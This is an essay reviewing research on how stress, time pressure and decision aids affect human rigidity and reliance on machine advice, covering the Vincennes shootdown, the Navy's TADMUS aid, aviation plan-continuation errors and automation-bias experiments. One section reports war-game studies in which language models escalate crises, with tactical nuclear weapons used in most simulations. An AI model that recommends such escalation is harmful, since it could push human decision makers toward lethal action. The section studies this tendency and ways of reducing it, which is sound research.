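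*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers made 87% of their assessments by matching features, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, to something they had encountered before. They made another 12% by building a story, which means working out a new explanation for facts that don't obviously fit together. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives almost the same figures for the study: 87%, 13% and 95%.

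These percentages describe the officers' methods, not their accuracy. Personal experience alone can't explain them, because the tactics were based on rules of engagement, the navy's instructions on when to warn, track or fire on a possible attacker. Still, the officers did not go straight from recognition to drastic action. They intended only 20 of the 80 actions to end the incident. The others were meant to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or put the ship in a better position (24).

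The US Navy began its research on decisions under stress after two disasters. In 1987, the captain of the USS Stark held fire on an approaching aircraft because he believed it was harmless, and it attacked his ship. The following year, the captain of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that he believed was attacking, killing everyone aboard. His crew had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five of them, at separate displays, reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's recordings later showed that it was climbing.

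The official investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the error. Hutchins and colleagues also blame the display, which showed no history of an aircraft's altitude, so the crew had to remember an earlier figure and compare it with the current one. We can't tell from this incident alone how much of the error came from stress and how much from the display.

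As groundwork for a new decision aid, Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of experienced officers on simulated versions of the existing equipment. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest in each. The pairs made an average of 14 serious errors and carried out only about half the actions their rules required. Most errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship when an approaching aircraft came within firing range. Officers improperly fired on an aircraft only twice, both times after skipping a required check or warning.

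Many of these errors were not rigidity, though failing to act can be a form of it. Hutchins and colleagues attribute them mainly to overloaded memory and attention. An officer may forget whether he has already warned an aircraft, for example, without being unwilling to change his mind. The result resembles that of the recent Melbourne experiment, in which stressed volunteers who ran out of time looked at more items but spent less time on each.

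Morrison and colleagues do report one clear form of rigidity in these early tests. Some teams formed an initial view of whether an aircraft was a threat and kept it throughout the scenario regardless of new information. Officers also judged aircraft by old intelligence, or by what similar aircraft had done. The researchers link such errors to time pressure and ambiguous information, but don't report how often they occurred.

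### Crews who continue the plan

Fire commanders become rigid too. Klein and colleagues describe a tendency to keep fighting a fire after it would be better to give up the building. When a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise, however, one commander abandoned that building and several others and moved his crews back to the alleys, where they could stop the fire. One of his subordinates strongly disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire, which the commander thought would have exposed the whole block to the fire.

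Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, call the same failing in aviation a plan-continuation error. The crew sticks to its original plan despite cues that conditions have changed, for example by continuing a landing as a storm reaches the airport. Most of these errors occur during approach and landing.

The best-known count of plan continuation errors starts from a 1994 review of airline accidents by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The review found that tactical decision errors, which are poor choices about how to conduct the flight, contributed to about two-thirds of the accidents. In a later analysis, Orasanu and other colleagues classed about three-quarters of those errors as plan continuation. A crew can make several errors in a single accident, so we can't conclude that half of the accidents involved plan continuation.

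Orasanu and colleagues also cite counts showing that plan-continuation errors featured in 62% of bad-weather accidents among private pilots and small commercial operators, and in 35% of the incident reports they filed about weather decisions. In about two-thirds of those reports, the pilots wrote that they should have done something differently.

All these counts begin with flights on which something went wrong, and crews normally continue as planned. Suppose 1,000 crews meet doubtful weather, and 900 continue while 100 divert. Three of the crews that continue have accidents, as does one that diverts. Three-quarters of the accidents then follow a decision to continue, even though crews that divert are three times as likely to have one. An investigator who knows how a flight ended may also find the warning signs clearer than the crew did. The counts show that continuing too long is a common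 feature of accidents, but they can't show how often experienced crews do it.

Researchers at MIT avoided part of this problem by studying how pilots dealt with thunderstorms instead of studying accidents. In 1999, they found that pilots were more likely to fly through a storm rather than around it as they got closer to the airport. This suggests that people become more committed to a plan as they get closer to the goal, although some of those pilots may have had good reasons to go on.

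Even a calm crew could make a plan-continuation error if it is running late. Orasanu and colleagues suggest that crews make these errors because they underestimate the risk, overestimate their ability to handle it, or give way to pressure over delays and costs. In their survey of pilots at a major US airline, 79% of the risks that came to mind concerned physical safety, but pilots said that delays, costs and professional trouble affected their decisions more often.

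### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who showed that intuitive judgment is often wrong, and Gary Klein, who showed how well it can work, tried to settle their differences and found that they agreed on most points. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. People can acquire this skill only under two conditions.

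For people to develop expertise in decisions, their environment must be regular, meaning that observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. Poker is uncertain but regular, because good bets pay off more often than bad ones. People also need long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and neonatal nurses can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events can't, because their environment offers too little to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions depends on such conditions.

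People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

The conditions help explain why the experts in these studies performed so unevenly. A commander who has found the source of a fire should see the smoke turn whitish within about a minute, and if it doesn't, he knows to look elsewhere. A naval officer who warns off an aircraft may never learn whether it meant to attack. A pilot who continues into doubtful weather usually lands safely. Each safe landing makes continuing seem wiser than it is, so this kind of practice could make a person more rigid.

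People can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and the chiefs at the pumping station knew house fires rather than burning oil tanks. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is unfamiliar as a sign of real expertise, but they also conclude that people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. Confidence is a bad guide because it depends more on whether the evidence is consistent than on how good it is. The engineer might feel sure after seeing three alerts that agree, even if all three came from the same faulty log.

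The two conditions concern how a person acquires a skill. They don't establish whether the person can still use it under acute stress, or whether people who monitor AI systems get the kind of practice that would produce it.

### Telling skill from rigidity

Two engineers might get the same alert in the middle of the night, glance at one log, decide that the clean-up script has failed again and restart the agent within 20 seconds. Even if one has recognised a pattern and the other is stuck in a habit, an observer would see no difference. Both act quickly, consider only one explanation and may feel certain, and both are right if the script was at fault.

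If the deletions continue, the skilled engineer, who expected them to stop, takes the rising count as a sign that the diagnosis was wrong and looks for an intruder. The rigid engineer decides that the counter must be lagging and restarts the agent again.

Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, draw a similar distinction between making an assumption and suppressing uncertainty, based on 102 accounts by decision makers of how they had dealt with uncertainty. When information was missing, they mostly filled the gap with an assumption. This lets people act quickly on very little information, provided they drop the assumption once it conflicts with new evidence. An engineer who has assumed that the script is at fault and one who has suppressed the doubt will both restart the agent in the first minute.

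A researcher could tell pattern recognition from habit by giving people contrary evidence partway through a simulation, or by mixing typical cases with odd ones. People who are recognising patterns should slow down or look further when a case doesn't fit, whereas people acting from habit would handle odd cases as quickly as typical ones.

Organisations could collect similar evidence from real incidents. An incident log usually records what the engineer did, when, and how it turned out, so the entries for these two would be identical until the restart failed. If engineers also noted what they expected the restart to do and how soon, a reviewer could check whether they changed course when the expected result didn't come in time.

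## Does a structured machine assessment calm a crisis or speed escalation?

A machine that shows officers the evidence on both sides might help if they tend to keep their first view of an aircraft whatever it does next. The US Navy built such a display after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a small trial, experienced officers with the display noticed dangerous aircraft earlier and defended their ship more reliably, without taking more provocative actions. But in two later experiments, people on a simulated drone mission abandoned many correct answers because a robot disagreed with them at random.

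A machine's assessment can calm a crisis or make it worse, depending largely on whether the assessment is right. The experiments varied the help people got but not how stressed they were, so they can't show whether stress changes the effect of that help.

### What the ship's system recorded and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military jets. The flight's route took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

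The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its sensor data and much of what the operators did at their consoles. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these recordings with the crew's accounts.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
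|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III only | Mode III and, briefly, Mode II |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing (the system could not identify types) | An F-14 fighter |
| Altitude in the last minute | Rising from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Falling, to about 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed at missile launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots in one account |
| Route | Inside the airline corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Leaving its route for an attack position |

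The mistake about the F-14 began with the identification signal, a code that an aircraft sends in answer to a radio query. About three minutes after the airliner took off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, and it matched one that Iranian F-14s had used before. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport, but the indicator he was reading kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. The investigators think the indicator may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

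The supervisor announced an F-14 to the whole room. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used. Everyone could see the mistaken label, but the screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to look at a small readout on his own console to see that the aircraft was climbing. The label came from a person's judgment, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that entering it in the system created "a positive, authoritative identification".

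The label also changed the crew's warnings on a military emergency frequency. They first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14". Nobody answered, and the captain took the silence as a sign of hostile intent. The crew also sent warnings on a civilian emergency frequency, but the investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor it.

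When his air-defence officer asked to engage the aircraft at 20 miles, the captain waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. But when another officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, the captain only raised a hand to show that he had heard. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, after hearing that it was diving towards the ship.

Those reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose readings had been correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Others backed him up, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached this view independently. The air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data.

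Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. This would be an extreme form of rigidity. But the investigators also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out the aircraft's falling range and others may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his readout. A better display might prevent this kind of slip even if it didn't make a frightened person more open-minded.

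The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching during a battle and not answering. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's information.

Later accounts also differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections, says the aircraft was transmitting on "the civilian channel". But military aircraft also use that channel, Mode III, as the fact-checking site Snopes points out. The Department of Defense investigation adds that Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and sometimes flew along airline routes.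 Aegis therefore displayed information consistent with an airliner but did not classify the aircraft as one. The crew classified it as "unknown-assumed enemy" as it flew out over the sea, and as "F-14" about three minutes later.

The crew's version of events persisted after the battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

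### A display with the evidence on both sides

The Navy responded with a research programme called TADMUS, short for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. (Morrison and colleagues date the shootdown that prompted it to 1986, but the investigation leaves no doubt that it was 1988.) The programme developed a decision aid for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together decide whether to fire. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six modules:

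- Track summary listed an aircraft's current position, speed and altitude, with the aid's verdict on whether it was a threat.
- Track history drew the aircraft's altitude and range over time, and showed how far its weapons and the ship's own could reach.
- Response manager showed which actions the ship's rules required. Each had a bar marking the earliest and latest point at which it would work, and a pointer moved along the bars as the aircraft approached.
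- Basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against the aid's verdict, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it.
- Comparison to normal values used coloured squares to show whether each of eight features, such as the aircraft's radar signals, fitted a typical threat or a typical harmless aircraft.
- Track priority list and alerts ranked all the aircraft and ships that needed attention, with the next action due for each.

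Track history deals most directly with what went wrong on the Vincennes. An officer who glanced at it would have seen a line going up, without having to remember an earlier altitude or trust a colleague's shout. The "basis for assessment" module was the one meant to counter rigidity. The designers were concerned that people think of only a few explanations, base them on early information, and find it hard to add others later. They cite a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the analysts' tendency to favour confirming evidence.

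The table below imagines how this module might have presented Flight 655, using facts from the investigation.

| Evidence for a threat | Evidence against | Assumptions behind "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| It is flying towards the ship | It is climbing | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship |
| It has not answered warnings | It is inside an airline corridor | Its pilot can hear the warnings |
| It left an airport that fighters use | The ship has detected no fighter radar | A fighter would approach with its radar off |

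The third column may be the most useful, because it turns a vague doubt into something an officer can check. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is a threat only if it is armed, where the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look. Similarly, an engineer whose display read "intruder, assuming that nobody approved this job" would know to look for an approval.

Such a list would not have caught every error. If the supervisor had entered his Mode II reading, it would have appeared as a fourth item of evidence for a threat, and probably the most convincing one. The module was also limited to three possible conclusions (threat, non-threat or unknown), so an officer could compare them fairly and still miss an explanation the designers had not included.

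### The 1996 trial

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid with eight teams of expert naval officers in a simulated combat room. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with only their usual equipment and two with the aid added. The researchers varied the order to cancel out practice effects. Every scenario had many aircraft and ships, little time and several contacts whose intentions were hard to read.

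The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the aid identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Identifying them early is still valuable because it leaves more options open.

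Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They were no more likely to warn aircraft or illuminate them with fire-control radar. Both actions are provocative because the other side may see them as preparation for an attack. This is the trial's best evidence that a structured assessment can help people act sooner without making them more aggressive in general.

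However, eight teams are too few to rule out a modest rise in warnings and illumination. Some of the Navy's experts also doubted that these two actions were a good measure, because a commander who clearly understands the situation may rightly choose not to provoke anyone.

A more serious problem is that the trial measured how teams responded to threats but not how often they acted against harmless aircraft. The more timely defence could therefore reflect a lower threshold for acting rather than greater skill at telling threats from harmless aircraft. The improvement in identifying critical contacts makes greater skill more likely, but a count of mistaken attacks would have settled the question.

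The trial also gives only indirect evidence on rigidity. It tested whether teams that no longer had to read out basic data would spend more time discussing an aircraft's intentions. They exchanged less data but discussed intentions no more than before. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the aid about two-thirds of the time, mostly to the modules for quick decisions (track summary, track history and response manager). Officers thought the "basis for assessment" module helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it, so an overseer with three minutes left may skip this module, which is meant to make them reconsider.

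Officers disliked the comparison to normal values and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. The officers also asked for a way to override the aid's threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues explain that officers reach an intermediate conclusion, such as how urgent an aircraft is, and then build on it. An override would let an officer correct a wrong assessment, but it could also put an officer's mistake on a display that everyone trusts, as happened with the "F-14" label on the Vincennes. One remedy would be to keep the original assessment visible next to the officer's correction.

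The trial had no calm condition, so it can't show whether the aid helps stressed people more than calm ones. The researchers did not test the modules separately. They also did not deliberately give teams a wrong assessment to see whether the teams would notice, so we don't know whether officers used the evidence to check the aid's assessment or simply accepted it.

A larger experiment planned for the end of the programme would not have filled most of these gaps. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that would have both the aid and special training with eight that would have neither. Even a large improvement could have come from the training alone. Five other teams had used the aid without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure.

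### Checklists for medical crises

Hospitals use a simpler structured aid, the crisis checklist, which is a card or booklet that lists what to do in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. It involves no AI and does not assess the patient. Like the Navy's response manager, it helps people remember steps they know but may forget under stress.

Checklists have worked well for medical staff in simulated crises. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a plan for a study in emergency departments, summarises three experiments comparing staff with and without a checklist or similar aid. In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, staff in simulated surgical crises missed 23% of lifesaving steps without checklists and 6% with them. In a simulated intensive care unit, staff completed seven key items without a checklist and nine with one. On a simulated surgical ward, staff missed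 33% of critical steps without an aid and 10% with one.

In a later randomised trial, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, checklists had no significant effect on the care that primary care staff gave during simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. One reason may be that many staff lacked practical skills that a list can't supply. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of cases, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient. The earlier, more encouraging studies used volunteers in simulators, who may have been more willing or better prepared to follow a checklist.

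Both kinds of trial measured whether people carried out the right steps once an emergency was under way, so we can't tell from them whether a checklist helps someone who has misunderstood the emergency. A team that treats an allergic reaction as a heart attack could complete every item on the wrong card, and a long list might keep them busy while the patient gets worse. For the engineer with the database agent, a shutdown checklist would prevent forgotten steps. But unless it included a diagnostic step, such as "look for an approved job before revoking access", it would not help the engineer decide whether the deletions were legitimate.

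### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how many people followed a machine's advice when it was deliberately made worthless. The Navy did not test what its officers would do if the machine were wrong.

Participants imagined that they were operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, which agreed with theirs half the time, at random. They answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they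 had been right.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, who saw the robot either in person or projected on a screen. The second had 423 online participants, who saw one of three on-screen robots that differed in how human they looked and behaved. Neither experiment varied stress or time pressure. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but participants could view the final image for as long as they wanted.

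| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 65% to 69% of disagreements, whichever robot they saw.

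Accuracy fell because people often switched to the answer of a robot that disagreed at random. When someone is right 72% of the time, such a robot is right in only 28% of their disagreements. The low accuracy figures cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. Over all rounds, accuracy would have been roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

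People moved away from killing more readily than towards it. In both experiments, they were more likely to reverse their choice about firing if they had first answered "enemy" than if they had first answered "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues' statistical models imply that the odds of a reversal were about 2.1 times as high after "enemy" in the first experiment and 2.3 times as high in the second. Odds 2.3 times as high could mean, for example, that 75% of people who first answered "enemy" switched from firing to withdrawing, while 57% of those who first answered "civilian" switched from withdrawing to firing.

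On average, the robot's advice made people somewhat more cautious, probably because they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. But disagreement from a robot with no useful information still led many people to fire on a target they had first identified as civilian.

Whether this was "overtrust", as Holbrook and colleagues call it, depends on what participants could reasonably believe. The robot had told them that it could process images but might make mistakes. In the second experiment, participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. They were also more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed their identification had been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who did not. Someone who can barely remember an image has some reason to listen to a partner who seems to have seen it clearly.

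However, the robot contradicted participants in about half the rounds, which might have made them suspicious. Participants also followed its advice far more often than people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, who usually kept their own answer when an AI disagreed. The drone task gave participants no feedback and nothing to check the advice against, which may explain much of the difference.

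The robot's agreement may affect rigidity more than its disagreement does. In both experiments, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An engineer who suspects an intruder could become surer in the same way if a tool reports one based on the same faulty log. The experiments ended each round without presenting contrary evidence, so they can't show whether the extra confidence would have made people harder to correct.

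Unlike the Navy's aid, Holbrook's robot gave a verdict without evidence. If it had been required to list its reasons, people might have seen that it had none, but they might also have found a confident list more persuasive. To test this directly, researchers could give experienced overseers a wrong assessment, with the evidence for and against it in one condition and only the verdict in the other.

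### Do language models lean towards escalation?

A decision aid could also speed escalation if its advice consistently favoured drastic action. This is a concern with large language models, which can now summarise a crisis and propose responses in seconds but often escalate in war games. In a study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each played eight imaginary nations over 14 days, and all five were prone to sudden escalation.

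Newer models behaved similarly in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never accommodated the other side or withdrew, even under acute pressure. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, appeared in 95% of the simulations.

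League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, question whether the models cause escalation. In their game, models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the goal matters, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let models write their own moves, while Payne's gave them a menu, so they can't tell which difference explains the contrasting results.

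Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings can also have a large effect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Each action was scored from −2 for a step such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Asking the model to write about how to de-escalate before acting lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's answers lowered it by 48%. The nations still became more aggressive as the game went on, but less so.

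Advice can score low on escalation and still be bad. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their other aims, so a model that recommended peace talks during an invasion would score well. The equivalent for the engineer would be a tool that never recommends a shutdown, no matter how many records are disappearing.

All these models were playing national leaders, and no human had to decide whether to accept what they proposed. The results show that a model's choices can depend heavily on the goal and wording it is given, but not how much those choices would influence an overseer. A company could test its own tool before relying on it by giving it the same incident several times, telling it to prevent data loss in some runs and to keep the service running in others. If the tool's account of what the agent is doing changes with the goal, the engineer should not treat that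 account as evidence.

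## Does pressure make people lean harder on machine advice?

Time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine's advice, but usually only a little, and in some tasks it has no measurable effect. Part of the increase is sensible, because people judge less well on their own when hurried, so good advice helps them more. There is less evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with logic puzzles, in which people saw the AI's answer before working out their own.

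Nearly all of these experiments varied time pressure rather than acute stress. In one that induced acute stress, mostly in serving members of the US military, stress had no overall effect on how often participants followed an AI's advice.

### Why pressure could work either way

Suppose the engineer's structured assessment attributes the deletions to an intruder. To check this, the engineer would have to open the access log, find the agent's recent logins and compare them with the usual ones, which might take two of the five available minutes. Accepting the assessment takes a few seconds. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) started *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* from the expectation that people short of time rely more on automation to cope with the extra work.

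Hurried people also have a good reason to give advice more weight. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to give the advice a weight of

w = σ²(own) / [σ²(own) + σ²(advice)]

where σ is the typical size of each error. If the engineer and the tool are both typically off by 10 points, w is 0.5. If haste increases the engineer's typical error to 15 points while the tool's stays at 10, w rises to 225/325, or about 0.69. A higher weight of advice under pressure is therefore a fault only if people move further towards the advice than their own loss of accuracy justifies, or get worse at telling good advice from bad.

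Pressure could also reduce reliance, because people need time to read advice and reconsider. An engineer who is already restarting the agent may never look at the assessment. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), Cao and colleagues (2023) found that giving people less time to study a problem before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after the advice arrived usually reduced reliance.

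Threat-rigidity theory doesn't settle whether pressure makes people rely more on machine advice, because a person's best-learned response could be either to trust their own first impression or to follow the tool's recommendation.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, both alone and with an AI. Of the experts, 25 were pathologists, and most had worked in the field for more than 15 years. Both alone and with the AI, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images, with a countdown on the screen. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

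The table shows how far the experts' estimates were from the true percentage, on average.

| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI made the experts more accurate. It also seems to have reduced the harm from the time limit, which added 1.7 points to their average error when they worked alone but only 0.5 when they had the AI. However, chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.46).

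To count how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA test requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. For example, if the true figure was 15%, an expert who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% had gone from correct to incorrect. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. Judged by this threshold alone, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

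Wrong advice overturned 19 of 280 judgments (7%) both with and without the time limit. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence is weak because it rests on 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The difference between the two averages is less than one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually want about twice.

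The evidence that the AI's estimate had a stronger pull under pressure is better. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate

| | b₁ (expert's first estimate) | b₂ (AI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
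| Ten seconds | 0.50 | 0.48 |

For a given first estimate, raising the AI's figure by 10 points raised the final estimate by 4.1 points without the time limit and by 4.8 with it. In both cases, the experts gave their own estimate slightly more weight than the AI's. Average reliance on a separate 0-to-1 measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). Experts also moved toward the AI's figure when it was further from the truth than their own, though less strongly.

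That second measure doesn't distinguish moves towards the advice from moves away from it. It divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. An engineer who starts at 20%, receives advice of 80% and drops to 10% has moved away from the advice, so the ordinary weight of advice is about −0.17. On this measure the engineer scores 0.125, which wrongly indicates a small move towards the advice.

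The experts gave their two estimates two weeks apart, and nobody estimated twice without the AI. People rarely give exactly the same figure twice. An expert's estimate could drift from 22% to 28%, crossing the 25% threshold, without the AI's influence. If the AI was also wrong, the researchers would have counted this as automation bias. Drift could also inflate the AI's apparent pull on the estimates. The AI's figures and an expert's second estimate both tend to follow the true percentage, so b₂ would probably be above zero even if the experts had ignored the AI. And if estimates drift more when people have only ten seconds, the time limit would lower b₁ for that reason alone. A control group that estimated twice without the AI would show how much of the effect comes from the AI.

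### Faces, luggage and logic puzzles

In other experiments, people gave their first answer only moments before they saw the advice, which largely removes the problem of drift. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the US public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether they belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Neither answer had a time limit.

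| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.)

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for less time, and the system helped them more. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they also point out that people who are wrong more often will disagree more often with an accurate system. Dividing the share of changed answers by the share of wrong first answers gives a rough estimate of how often people gave way when the system contradicted them. The result is about 48% for two seconds of viewing, 49% for five and 46% for ten. People therefore gave way only slightly more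 often under pressure, and most of the increase in changed answers came from having more disagreements to resolve.

Participants would have done better to rely on the system more, since it was right far more often than they were, even after they saw its advice. But they also followed it when it was wrong. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy after the advice fell by a relative 44% with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The larger drops at two and five seconds could reflect harm from time pressure, but the differences were not statistically significant. The system was wrong on only two pairs in each condition, so the experiment could not have detected a modest effect.

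An experiment on airport security found no sign that time pressure made people rely more on machine advice. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices had either five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, which showed the researchers how much of the bag they searched. For half the bags, an automated aid first indicated whether a weapon was present, and it was right 85% of the time.

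People with five seconds were less accurate than people with ten (84% against 90%), whether or not they had the aid. The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88% to 86%. People searched less of the harmless bags when they had the aid's verdict, which shows they used it, but the experiment found no evidence that they depended on it more when they had less time. With only 45 people split between the two time limits, a small effect could have gone undetected.

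Being rushed also made the screeners worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (sensitivity fell from 2.8 to 2.0) and less willing to report a threat. The Melbourne volunteers who packed imaginary bags were similarly reluctant to say "yes" when they were stressed and ran out of time. In the screening experiment, a late answer counted as "no threat", which may explain some of the change.

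Two of the same researchers tested whether the timing of the advice matters. In Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag. When the aid's advice came before their own inspection, time pressure harmed their performance as much as it harmed that of people working without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the people without an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. But these results concern performance, and people can perform worse under pressure without relying on the aid any less.

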